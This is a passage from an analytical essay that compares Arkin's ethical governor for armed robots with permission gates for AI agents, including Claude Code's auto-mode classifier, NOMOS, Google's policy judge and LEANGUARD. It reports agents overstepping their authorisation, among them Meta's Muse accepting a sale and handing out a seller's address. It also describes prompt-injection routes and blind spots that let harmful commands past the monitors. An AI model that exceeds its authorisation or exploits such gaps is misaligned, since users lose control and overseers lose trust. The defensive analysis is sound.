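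Yu and colleagues point out that an attacker could also become a known counterparty by sending the user a small unsolicited payment. The gate would then apply its rule correctly and allow a transfer to the attacker. AgentDojo's attacks can't test this because they change the text of existing records and can't create new ones.

Stricter rules about sources block more legitimate work in some settings than in others. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the NOMOS gate cut attack success from 70.5% to zero, but it also cut the share of attack-free tasks the agent completed from 90.5% to 14.3%. Those tasks often involve opening a link that a colleague posted or writing to a channel that the agent has just found. A rule that accepts only targets the user named rejects these links and channels along with an attacker's.

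*TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep such discovered information usable. Before the agent reads anything else, the system turns the user's request into a contract that specifies which missing values the agent may look up and from which sources. A workspace search may supply the recipient of a report, but it can't authorise a second email or a different file. Zhou and Zhang make the same distinction in their survey, where a trusted directory may identify an authorised recipient but can't approve further disclosure.

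This limits what false information can do but doesn't correct it. Liao and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the fields that determine an action's target are authentic. If an attacker has changed the recipient in a source that the contract trusts, the report goes to the wrong person.

Arkin's governor similarly depended on perception and outside intelligence, but the likely errors differ. Its certainty thresholds guarded against misidentifying a target, such as mistaking a civilian for a soldier. Such thresholds would not stop a payment to a planted account number, because the payment gate would read the number correctly.

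Outside intelligence is the closer parallel, because someone else chose what to report and may be mistaken or lying. Arkin's group left open how to weigh such reports against the aircraft's own sensor data. NOMOS avoids this problem by accepting two sources and rejecting all others. This always gives a definite answer, but the gate cannot use a second, independent source, such as the company's published bank details, to confirm that the account number in the bill is genuine.

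## A model that judges each action in Claude Code's auto mode

The rules in NOMOS, Progent and Sapien mostly compare names, amounts and account numbers, which software can read exactly. Much of the damage an agent could do on a programmer's computer is harder to describe that way. For example, deleting a branch (a separate line of work in a project's version history) is routine if the branch is old and belongs to the user but harmful if a colleague still needs it, and the command can look the same in both cases.

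Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs shell commands. In its original mode, it asks the user before taking most of these actions. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second language model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for interactive sessions.

Sharkey objected that Arkin's governor depended on other systems to classify the situation correctly. In auto mode, the classifier itself has to recognise what a command would do, decide whether the user wanted it, and apply the rules. A misclassification is therefore a failure of the gate. Anthropic has published some of the classifier's error rates.

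### Which actions the classifier reviews

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that most actions never reach the classifier. Tools that only read or search files run without review, and so do commands the user has approved in advance. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip review, because reviewing them would slow routine coding and people can inspect the changes later through version control. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

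Auto mode suspends any broad approvals a user has already given, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most damaging commands run without review. Anthropic concedes that its list of approvals to suspend is bound to be incomplete.

Auto mode therefore doesn't provide complete mediation, because Anthropic judged in advance that some types of action are safe enough to skip the check.

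The review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word answer, yes to block or no to allow, and is instructed to err towards blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it gives a final answer. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is only occasionally needed.

### What the classifier reads

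The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode removes the agent's own explanations and the results that tools return.

Anthropic left out the agent's explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved a deletion. It left out the tool results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address, and the agent tries to follow it. The classifier never receives the file's contents, but it can still block the command because the user never asked to send passwords there.

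Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's text and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. A version given only the tool calls missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

Under this design, the classifier can't read the results of the agent's queries. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a query result or made it up, or whether a result showed that the job belongs to someone else.

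A separate scanner checks tool results for planted instructions before the agent reads them. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning for the agent.

### Block rules and the user's consent

The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty default block rules, in four groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Destroying or leaking data | Mass deletion of cloud storage; sending internal data outside |
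| Weakening security | Switching off logs; changing the agent's own permissions |
| Crossing trust boundaries | Running code copied from an outside project; searching stored credentials for one that works |
| Bypassing review or affecting others | Releasing software to production, the live systems that customers use; changing jobs the agent did not create |

All of these rules are English sentences, and Anthropic ranks them in its documentation. Hard rules, such as the ban on leaking data, block an action whatever the user has requested. Soft rules block an action unless a listed exception applies or the user explicitly requests it. The request must describe the exact action. For example, a user can authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, by writing "force-push this branch" but not "clean up the repo".

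Mission orders in Arkin's governor could never lift a prohibition, so only auto mode's hard rules resemble the governor's laws of war. The soft rules have no counterpart there, and they make the safety decision depend partly on how the classifier interprets the user's words.

### Refusals and missing answers

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user how to proceed. If the agent is running in an automated process with no user to ask, the program ends.

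In auto mode, Claude Code also refuses a call if Anthropic's server is supposed to review it but returns no answer, perhaps because the request timed out.

A missing fact can make auto mode too strict or too lenient, depending on the fact. According to Anthropic, auto mode treats any storage service or internal website that the user hasn't listed as untrusted, so a gap in the list blocks harmless work. But it assumes that a repository, the store that holds a project's code, is private unless its address or something in the conversation indicates otherwise. If the repository is public and nothing the classifier reads reveals this, the limits on publishing confidential material may not apply. Similarly, the governor's cemetery rule blocked nothing when the cemetery was missing from the map.

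### Error rates in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| | 10,000 real calls by Anthropic staff | 52 real overeager actions | 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error measured | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions let through | Harmful actions let through |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

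The first stage misses few harmful calls but also flags about one harmless call in twelve. The second stage clears nearly all of those harmless calls, along with some of the harmful ones the first stage flagged.

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because agents really attempted these actions while trying to solve a user's problem. The rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) is wide, from about 9% to 30%. The interval for the synthetic leaks is narrower, about 4% to 7%, but those were generated examples rather than actions agents attempted in real use.

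The interval accounts only for chance. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it. The set therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may miss a larger share of those.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the command as a dangerous one, such as a deletion or a force-push, but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, it took a request to clean up a set of proposed changes as permission to force-push them. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

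### What the rates imply when harm is rare

The chance that a blocked call is harmful depends on how common harmful calls are. If, for illustration, one call in 1,000 is harmful, then 100,000 calls include 100 harmful ones. With a 17% miss rate, the classifier blocks 83 of these and lets 17 through. It also blocks 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless calls, or about 400. Of the 483 blocks, 83 are correct, or roughly one in six.

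In general, if h is the share of calls that are harmful, m the miss rate and f the false positive rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f]

The result changes a great deal with h.

| Assumed share of harmful calls | Harmful calls let through, per 100,000 calls | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 170 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
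| 1 in 1,000 | 17 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 2 | about 8 | 400 | 2% |

The uncertainty about the 52 cases affects the estimate of harm much more than the estimate of interruptions. If one call in 1,000 is harmful, a miss rate of 9% would let through 9 harmful calls per 100,000 calls, and a miss rate of 30% would let through 30. The share of blocks that are correct would fall only from 19% to 15%.

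A wrong block does little harm in auto mode, because the agent usually finds another way after one retry, whereas a harmful call may be irreversible. A low share of correct blocks is therefore tolerable, but it makes the number of blocks a poor measure of the classifier's usefulness. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a refusal, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, wrong blocks alone would produce that figure if each session had about 26 calls.

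### An independent test with ambiguous requests

At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous or information about the user's systems was missing. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the classifier under such conditions in April. They wrote 128 requests for routine operations work, such as deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs and restarting services.

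Some requests named a single target, and others described a group, such as the stale jobs in a range of ticket numbers. Each simulated system contained the permitted targets and similar ones that belonged to someone else or that the request didn't cover. A fixed rule based on ticket number, owner and environment determined which targets the agent was allowed to change.

The agent attempted 253 actions that would have changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe. Auto mode let 115 of the unsafe actions through (81.0%, 95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

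| | Unsafe actions let through | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 actions that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 actions that it did not review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from actions the classifier never judged. More than a third of the 253 actions fell under auto mode's exemption for routine project work. That exemption suits ordinary source code but is riskier in projects whose files also control running systems. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a paper on approving the actions of coding agents, reports that the exemption still applied in October.

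The classifier also let through 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did review, which the exemption can't explain. The choice of tasks probably accounts for much of this. Ji and colleagues deliberately made the right and wrong targets nearly alike, while Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work and were conspicuous enough for someone to catch. Ji and colleagues stress that the two figures aren't directly comparable and don't contradict each other.

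The tasks also depended on facts that the classifier didn't have. A command to cancel one job looks harmless unless the reader knows whose job it is. Ji and colleagues point out that checking this would require information about the system's state, which the classifier doesn't receive in auto mode. They suspect that the classifier judged actions by how broad they looked. Unsafe actions passed 94.4% of the time when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered a wide group, though the mix of tasks explains part of that difference.

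The classifier also blocked actions more readily on production systems and other high-impact targets. Its miss rate was 74.7% for these targets, compared with 88.1% for low-impact ones, but it wrongly blocked 34.8% of safe actions on high-impact targets, compared with 9.2% on low-impact ones.

The job-cancellation tasks closely resemble one of Anthropic's examples of an action that auto mode blocks, in which a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. Auto mode blocked 15 of 32 unsafe actions in these tasks.

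Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode, compared with 29.7% when it ran with no permission checks. Ji and colleagues used one agent model and ran each request once. A language model labelled the actions, although a human agreed with 44 of the 50 labels in a sample. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April. The 81% miss rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails today in normal use, but it is good evidence that a miss rate measured on one kind of work can be far too low for another.

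### Giving the classifier more facts

Anthropic's later changes suggest that the classifier's lack of information was a large part of the problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier caught far more planted dangerous commands than human reviewers did. It also describes a two-week trial in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains changes that a command could destroy.

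Apollo tested the new version on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects from an agent in normal use, so the 7% doesn't replace the 17%.

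Another evaluation in the same post is less informative about the classifier. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, found that no prompt injection succeeded against three of Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% succeeded on average against its latest models, so the classifier had very little to stop.

### Google's plain-language policies

Google offers a comparable gate to companies that run agents on its Gemini platform. Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* reported on the gate in November 2026, when it was in preview. A company writes its rules in plain English, and a language model checks each proposed tool call against those rules and against the user's request. The call must pass both checks. Google calls the rules the "Rules of Engagement" for agents, although its documentation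 doesn't mention Arkin.

In Google's example, a finance team's agent can read files, send email and delete drafts. Under its one policy, the agent may send unreleased quarterly results only to company addresses until the earnings announcement. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. When the agent then encounters hidden instructions in a planning document to delete some drafts, the judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

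This policy depends on the date of the announcement, which the rule doesn't contain. Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, advises companies to put such facts in the agent's system instructions, the standing text that a developer gives an agent. If the date there is wrong, the judge may apply the policy correctly but to the wrong period.

Sehrawat also warns that verdicts "may vary" because a language model produces them. The same email could pass one day and fail the next under an unchanged policy, which can't happen with a rule-based gate. She recommends reviewing verdicts in a trial mode before enforcing them.

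That is hard to justify for some of Google's simpler examples, such as a rule against automatic refunds above $75, because ordinary code can compare two numbers and get the same answer every time. A model judge is more useful when the rule mentions "unreleased quarterly results", because nobody has to define in code which sentences in an email reveal them.

Google's judge also receives the chat history, and the documentation describes nothing like Anthropic's removal of tool results. The judge may therefore have more facts, but also more text that an attacker could have planted. Like auto mode, it has gaps in coverage, because it doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which the model sends piece by piece as it produces them.

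### Arkin's certainty threshold and the model judge

Arkin's design separated perception from decision. The perception system gave each label a certainty, and the governor compared that certainty with a threshold set before the flight. A model judge takes in the conversation, the proposed call and the rules together and returns a verdict, without producing a separate label whose certainty could be compared with a threshold.

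This makes errors harder to locate. Arkin's group could confirm that the governor's rules worked by giving it correct assertions, and test perception separately. When a model judge gives a wrong verdict, it may have misread the command, the user's wishes or the rule. Anthropic could still trace most of the misses it examined to the question of whether the user had consented. Google's judge records a reason for each verdict, but the same model writes that reason, which may not be the real cause of the verdict.

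Auto mode's level of caution is also harder to adjust than the governor's. Arkin's planners could raise the threshold for combatants and leave every other class alone. Auto mode's two stages differ only in their final instruction. The first stage tells the model to err towards blocking, and the second asks it to reason carefully. The second instruction produced far fewer false positives but let more overeager actions through, and Anthropic could learn this only by testing the wording.

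Arkin's numbers were also weak because his group assumed that the robot could measure its own uncertainty. A threshold of 0.9 means little if only 60% of the people given that score are combatants.

Unlike Arkin's governor, a model judge can draw conclusions that nobody programmed. Auto mode relies on this ability, for instance when the classifier works out what a script would do before the agent runs it. This ability partly answers Sharkey's complaint that the governor lacked common sense. It does less to address his complaint about perception, because the classifier can't use facts it never receives, such as who owns a job.

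Developers can restore some of the separation by adding fixed rules that apply before the classifier runs. In Claude Code, the classifier can't override a rule that forbids a command. Vorwerck describes how engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use such rules to forbid recursive deletes, which erase a folder and everything in it. The rules always produce the same result for the same command, but they match its text, and Anthropic warns that a rule written for one form of a command can miss the same command written another way.

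## Who authorises in Arkin's design and in permission prompts

Auto mode's classifier took over decisions that Claude Code's users had been making one command at a time. Arkin's design also relied on a person's consent, but the operator consented to the whole mission before it began. The responsibility advisor, a component that Arkin and colleagues described in 2009, obtained this consent.

Arkin's group was answering Sparrow's early argument that someone must be responsible for any war crime, and that blaming a commander for what a fully autonomous robot did would be unjust. The group thought people could solve this problem by explicitly accepting responsibility at each stage, but conceded that the advisor would not settle every case.

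### What the operator accepts before a mission

The prototype takes the operator through five steps. First, the operator enters their name, military ID number and date of last training, and a server standing in for a military network verifies them. The operator then picks a mission from a list that a commander has already approved. Next, the advisor displays the mission's obligations in plain language, one at a time, and the operator ticks a box for each. After each obligation, the advisor shows news reports of similar events, with the relevant laws of war. Fourth, the operator must accept, in the same way, any prohibitions that have changed since their training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the obligations and prohibitions to the governor.

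Obligations get the most attention because only an obligation can authorise an attack. Operators learn the standing prohibitions in training, so they need to hear only about changes before a mission.

Arkin and colleagues had implemented only part of the advisor. They reported one feasibility test, in which an experimenter played a naive user on two missions. In the cemetery mission, the advisor correctly displayed both the obligation to attack and the prohibition on attacking near cultural property. In the other, which re-enacted a video of a helicopter pilot being ordered to kill a wounded man, it displayed the rules on prisoners. The test showed that the right text appeared on the screen, but the group was still studying whether operators who used the advisor would follow the laws of war more closely, and gave no results.

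### Overriding the governor

The operator can override the governor in either direction. Let G be true if the governor permits firing, and V be true if the operator overrides it. The weapon can fire when

G ⊕ V

is true, which means that exactly one of the two is true.

| Governor | Operator | Weapon | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't fire | No override | Can't fire | Nobody |
| Don't fire | Override | Can fire | Two people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior |
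| Fire | No override | Can fire | Nobody |
| Fire | Override | Can't fire | The operator alone, with immediate effect |

Arkin told Communications of the ACM that the operator's stop control was "like a big red button". Forcing an attack that the governor has blocked takes much longer. The operator has to read why the attack appears to break each prohibition and tick each one off. The software then logs the override and notifies lawyers in the US military and international authorities. Arkin hoped this would discourage illegal attacks. After an override, the robot counts as an extension of the soldier, and the people who overrode the governor take full responsibility.

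Arkin and colleagues were unsure whether to allow forced attacks at all. Walzer had argued that a commander facing an imminent catastrophe might break the laws of war, and they thought this might justify the option. But they also wrote that leaving it out might be wise, so that the system could err only by not firing.

Taken literally, the formula could let the weapon fire after the operator has tried to stop it. Suppose the governor permits an attack, the operator uses the override to stop it, and the governor then recalculates and withdraws its permission. If the override is still set, G is false and V is true, so the weapon can fire. The two-person requirement would presumably prevent this, but it isn't part of the formula. A stop signal that always took priority would be safer.

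### How carefully people read permission prompts

A permission prompt in Claude Code lets the user approve or deny one command just before the agent runs it. The user doesn't have to study rules beforehand or sign for the whole session. Anthropic published data on these prompts in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team plans.

Users approve 97% of the prompts. This rate alone is weak evidence of how closely they pay attention, because most commands are harmless and approving them is correct. Anthropic compares it with the rate for plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before starting. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they do push back when they have something substantial to consider. But they may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rates don't measure the same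 thing.

The controlled study is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

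The published figures also show how far the two overlapped.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so they were least useful on the commands that most needed a second check.

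The testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random, so part of the fall may be due to differences between testers who got through that many prompts and those who didn't. Fatigue within a session can't be the main reason they stopped so few overall, because they approved about five in six dangerous commands even near the start.

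The testers had none of their own code at risk, which may have made them careless, though knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The study doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands. Anthropic was using the results to justify changing a default, which would also let its models work unattended for longer.

The gap is so wide that these weaknesses probably don't reverse it for obviously dangerous commands. They could matter more for commands that look harmless, which the classifier handled badly in the tests by Ji and colleagues. A user who recognised a colleague's job might do better.

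Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A language model rated the harm in each one and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users were working on their own projects, but they chose the mode themselves, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

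### Users who switch the checks off

Claude Code offers a partial test of Matthias's claim that operators may gain by defeating a governor, because a user can turn off the tool's permission checks without anyone else's agreement. According to Anthropic's figures as of June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that turns these checks off, and 62% of users had used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and many of those rules allowed any Python program.

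These figures support a modest version of Matthias's premise. Many operators will remove a check that slows them down if they can, even when a mistake could destroy their own work.

But the figures show little about why programmers skip the prompts. A programmer who skips them probably wants harmless commands to run without interruption, whereas Matthias had in mind an army that wants to do what the rules forbid. Anthropic says the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. A less intrusive gate can remove that motive, but it would not stop an army from wanting to bomb a hospital. The June figures predate auto mode becoming the default. If fewer sessions have started with the checks off since then, that would suggest that inconvenience was the main reason.

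The 25% is also a share of sessions, not people, and it includes work in disposable test environments as well as work on companies' live systems. It is therefore far from enough to support Matthias's conclusion that effective control is impossible. But it does show how much a gate depends on its user's patience when the user can switch it off without anyone else's approval.

Arkin's two-person requirement addresses this weakness. Auto mode has no equivalent, even for its hard rules, such as the ban on leaking data. A user who wants to do something these rules forbid can leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The user is the one acting if they run it themselves, much as an override in Arkin's design makes the robot an extension of the soldier.

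### The keyboard sale

Users can also give away more control than they intended. In September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator, let Meta's personal agent Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. The Los Angeles Times article *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that Muse made a deal with a buyer and gave him Robb's home address. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* describes the visit using Robb's screenshots. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm and waited. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!" He left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Robb learned about all of this afterwards from Muse.

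Robb first said he had approved none of this. SMARTmania's Czech report *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* describes what he and Meta's staff found when they went through the records. During setup, Muse had asked for permission to send messages to buyers, either once or permanently, and Robb had chosen "Allow Always". The message template contained the pickup address, which he had entered himself. He had expected Muse to ask him again before it accepted an offer. Meta said its review had found no breach of his privacy settings, and Robb said the company had promised to explain the permission more clearly.

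The gate may have worked as designed. Muse's actions pass through a separate component called Sentinel. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises the action and prompts the user only if it finds none. The permission Robb gave to send messages would have counted as one. But accepting a price, giving out an address and claiming to be at home can all be done by sending a message, so this one permission covered decisions with very different consequences. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* describes the problem as a gap between permission for a task and approval of an action.

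Afterwards, Robb told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup. This rule limits what a message can commit him to, which is closer to what he cared about. But he gave it as an instruction to the agent, so unless Sentinel also enforces it, it works only if the model follows it.

By November, Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) told users that every purchase needs approval and that they can choose how long other permissions last. The purchase rule might not have helped Robb, because he was selling. An expiry date wouldn't have helped either, because the deal went wrong within a day.

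### Who answers for an action that the gate allowed

In Arkin's design, several people accept responsibility before the robot can fire, including the person who writes the rules of engagement, the person who translates them into a form the software can use, and the operator who authorises the mission. If the robot then does something unlawful without an override, Arkin and colleagues hold that responsibility returns to those who designed, deployed and commanded it. They don't require whoever supplies the evidence, such as a map that omits a cemetery, to accept responsibility separately.

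Arkin's group was also replying to a 2004 paper by Matthias on what he called the responsibility gap. He argued that it is unjust to hold an operator responsible for a learning machine whose behaviour the operator can't predict or sufficiently control. The group answered that people could inspect the governor's rules, and that learning would not change them during a mission. The developer of a rule-based gate can give much the same answer. It is less convincing for a model judge, because people can read the judge's instructions without being able to predict how it will apply them to a particular command.

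A person's approval of a permission prompt may involve very little control, since the testers stopped only about one dangerous command in seven. If so, Matthias's point about fairness applies to the user as well, even though the user said yes. A record of the approval helps establish how something happened, but it doesn't prove that the user deserves the blame.

Robb chose the setting and typed in his address, but he misunderstood the prompt Meta had written. CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* warns that people may have limited recourse when an agent does something they never explicitly authorised. Anthropic tells users that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and still recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It doesn't say in its announcement who should bear the loss if the classifier lets a harmful command through.

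It seems fairest to hold responsible whoever could most easily have prevented the error. A user who approves a plainly worded request to delete a database has little excuse. If the classifier mistakes the deletion for routine work, its developer is better placed to prevent a repeat. If the policy never mentioned databases, the people who wrote it are at fault.

Someone also has to examine the record. Meta says that Muse lets the user consult a full log of its actions and of every permission the user has approved. Arkin's advisor would have sent its record of an override to lawyers who had no part in the decision and could act on the record.

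### Consent to a task or to each step

An agent can run hundreds of commands in a session, and few people will read hundreds of prompts carefully. When people approve the whole task, as in Arkin's design, they make fewer decisions and have more information for each one. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that users take such decisions more seriously.

Arkin's advisor also gave the governor the rules that the operator had accepted, and the governor enforced them. When a user approves a plan written in English, the agent can still depart from it unless a gate turns it into rules. Progent and Sapien could do this, and with Progent's approval of expansions, the user would need to approve again only when the agent needed wider permissions.

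The person also has to understand what the gate will enforce. Robb thought he had only allowed Muse to hold a conversation, but his permission also let it make the deal. A screen like the advisor's, saying plainly that Muse could accept offers and give out his address, might have prevented the misunderstanding. But an operator who ticks the same obligations before every flight may stop reading them, and a single test with an experimenter as the operator could not have revealed that.

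A person who consents in advance can't take account of facts that emerge later, such as the taxi parked beside the convoy. One solution is to approve the task but keep a particular step for oneself. In Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?*, a columnist describes asking OpenAI's agent Dots to cancel several subscriptions, on condition that she would press the unsubscribe button herself. The agent opened the right pages, notified her, and finished the job after she clicked.

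Meta requires approval for every purchase, and the rule is the same for all its users. Reserving steps this way works for agents as long as the steps are rare enough that people keep reading the approval requests, and easy for software to recognise. A purchase is easy to recognise, but a message that commits someone to a meeting at home is harder because the gate has to interpret the message to determine whether it needs approval.

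## Repairing a call and imposing a duty in LEANGUARD and AgenticRei

Most of the gates described so far can only allow a call, refuse it or ask a person. Arkin's governor also looked for a less harmful way to carry out an attack, and it permitted an attack only if a mission order required one. Two research systems from 2026 have similar features. LEANGUARD can search for a corrected version of a call it has refused, and AgenticRei can attach a duty to a call it permits.

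### How LEANGUARD decides

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) treats a tool call as a proposed change of state. A refund, for example, changes a shop's database to show that the customer has the money instead of the shop. Whether that change is acceptable depends on the state beforehand and on what happened earlier, including whether the order arrived, whether the customer confirmed the refund, and whether a previous attempt may already have gone through.

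The policies are programs in Lean, a language for writing software and proving theorems about it. Before each decision, the gate reads the relevant facts from the database. Text in a tool result never counts as evidence, so a planted note claiming that the customer has approved can't satisfy a rule about confirmation. The gate then applies the formula

allow = (P₁ ∨ … ∨ Pₖ) ∧ R₁ ∧ … ∧ Rₘ ∧ ¬F₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₙ ∧ E

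P₁ to Pₖ are permits, and at least one must be true. R₁ to Rₘ are requirements, such as the customer's confirmation, and all must be true. F₁ to Fₙ are prohibitions, and all must be false. E means that the software evaluated every condition without an error.

The governor's formula was similar, with obligations in place of permits. But a permit only allows the agent to use a type of tool, and doesn't show that anyone wants the action. The confirmation requirement is closer to Arkin's obligation test, because it allows a change only if the customer has agreed to exactly that change.

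The last term, E, affects what happens when evidence is missing. In Arkin's governor, a cemetery missing from the map did not block an attack. In LEANGUARD, missing data causes an error, and the gate refuses the call. The same rule would stop an attack if the list of landmarks failed to load, but not if the list loaded without the cemetery on it.

### What the proof covers

Sankar and colleagues defined the meaning of their policy language twice, once in the program that evaluates the rules and once, independently, in temporal logic, which describes the order of events. They proved that the two definitions agree for every policy and every history, so any call the gate allows satisfies the policy as written. Lean checks these proofs when someone builds the policy, so checking them doesn't slow down individual decisions.

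The proof rules out bugs in the evaluator, such as checking the wrong event when applying a rule about past events, but it can't show that the policy is right. For example, LEANGUARD would enforce the NOMOS rule that got payment requests backwards, and the theorem would still be true.

A language model drafted LEANGUARD's 45 rules for three customer-service policies, and people corrected them. Two of the rules are stricter than the original policies, and those two alone stopped 164 calls in the tests.

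The proof can't correct false evidence either. It assumes the facts the gate reads match the real state of the system and that every consequential call passes through the gate. It doesn't cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of consent. In the experiments, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly, for instance by leaving out the payment limit the customer had set. The gate allowed such calls because, according to its evidence, the customer had agreed.

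### Benchmark results

The team ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, once each on 278 tasks from τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark used in the NOMOS tests.

| | No gate | Gate, refusal only | Gate, refusal with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that ran | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Conversations in which a model judge found a violation | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
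| Refused actions that the agent later carried out correctly | – | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

The zeros in the first row follow from its definition, because it counts calls that the gate's own policy forbids. The judge's figures are more independent, but the judge was one of the tested models and lacked some of the gate's evidence. For instance, it flagged 18 roaming activations even though the customer's line was abroad.

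With explanations, the overall fall in completed tasks could be due to chance. The completion rate fell from 73.9% to 66.0% on the retail tasks but rose slightly on the airline and telephone tasks.

On DTap, a benchmark of prompt injections, the gate cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. It also cut the completion of harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the team had given the agents no permission to change anything. Telephone tasks rarely need changes, and their completion rate stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. A gate that permits no changes will stop every attack that needs one, so DTap doesn't show how well LEANGUARD separates harmful changes from useful ones.

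The gate checks only tool calls, and the 289 attacks that still succeeded did their harm through the agent's replies, for example by misstating a bill.

### A refund from refusal to repair

Suppose a customer returns a kettle she bought with one credit card, and the agent proposes refunding a different card. Most of the repairs in the paper involve refunds like this.

The gate refuses the call because it breaks the rule on where refunds may go. If the gate reports only that the call didn't run, the agent may well try again. In the tests, agents repeated the same call after 30% of refusals without an explanation and 22% of refusals with one.

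The explanation includes the failed rule and a hint in plain English. The agent can then tell the customer that the money must go back to the original card, ask her to confirm, and send a corrected call. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes a similar exchange, in which an agent that receives a warning either gives up or proposes a new call for the gate to check.

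In a repair, software finds the correction without using the language model. It keeps the tool fixed and tries up to 32 changes to the arguments, in order of preference. For the kettle, it would try the customer's other payment methods until it reached the original card, then produce that version of the call with a proof that the policy allows it. The search found an allowed version for 64 of 65 refused returns.

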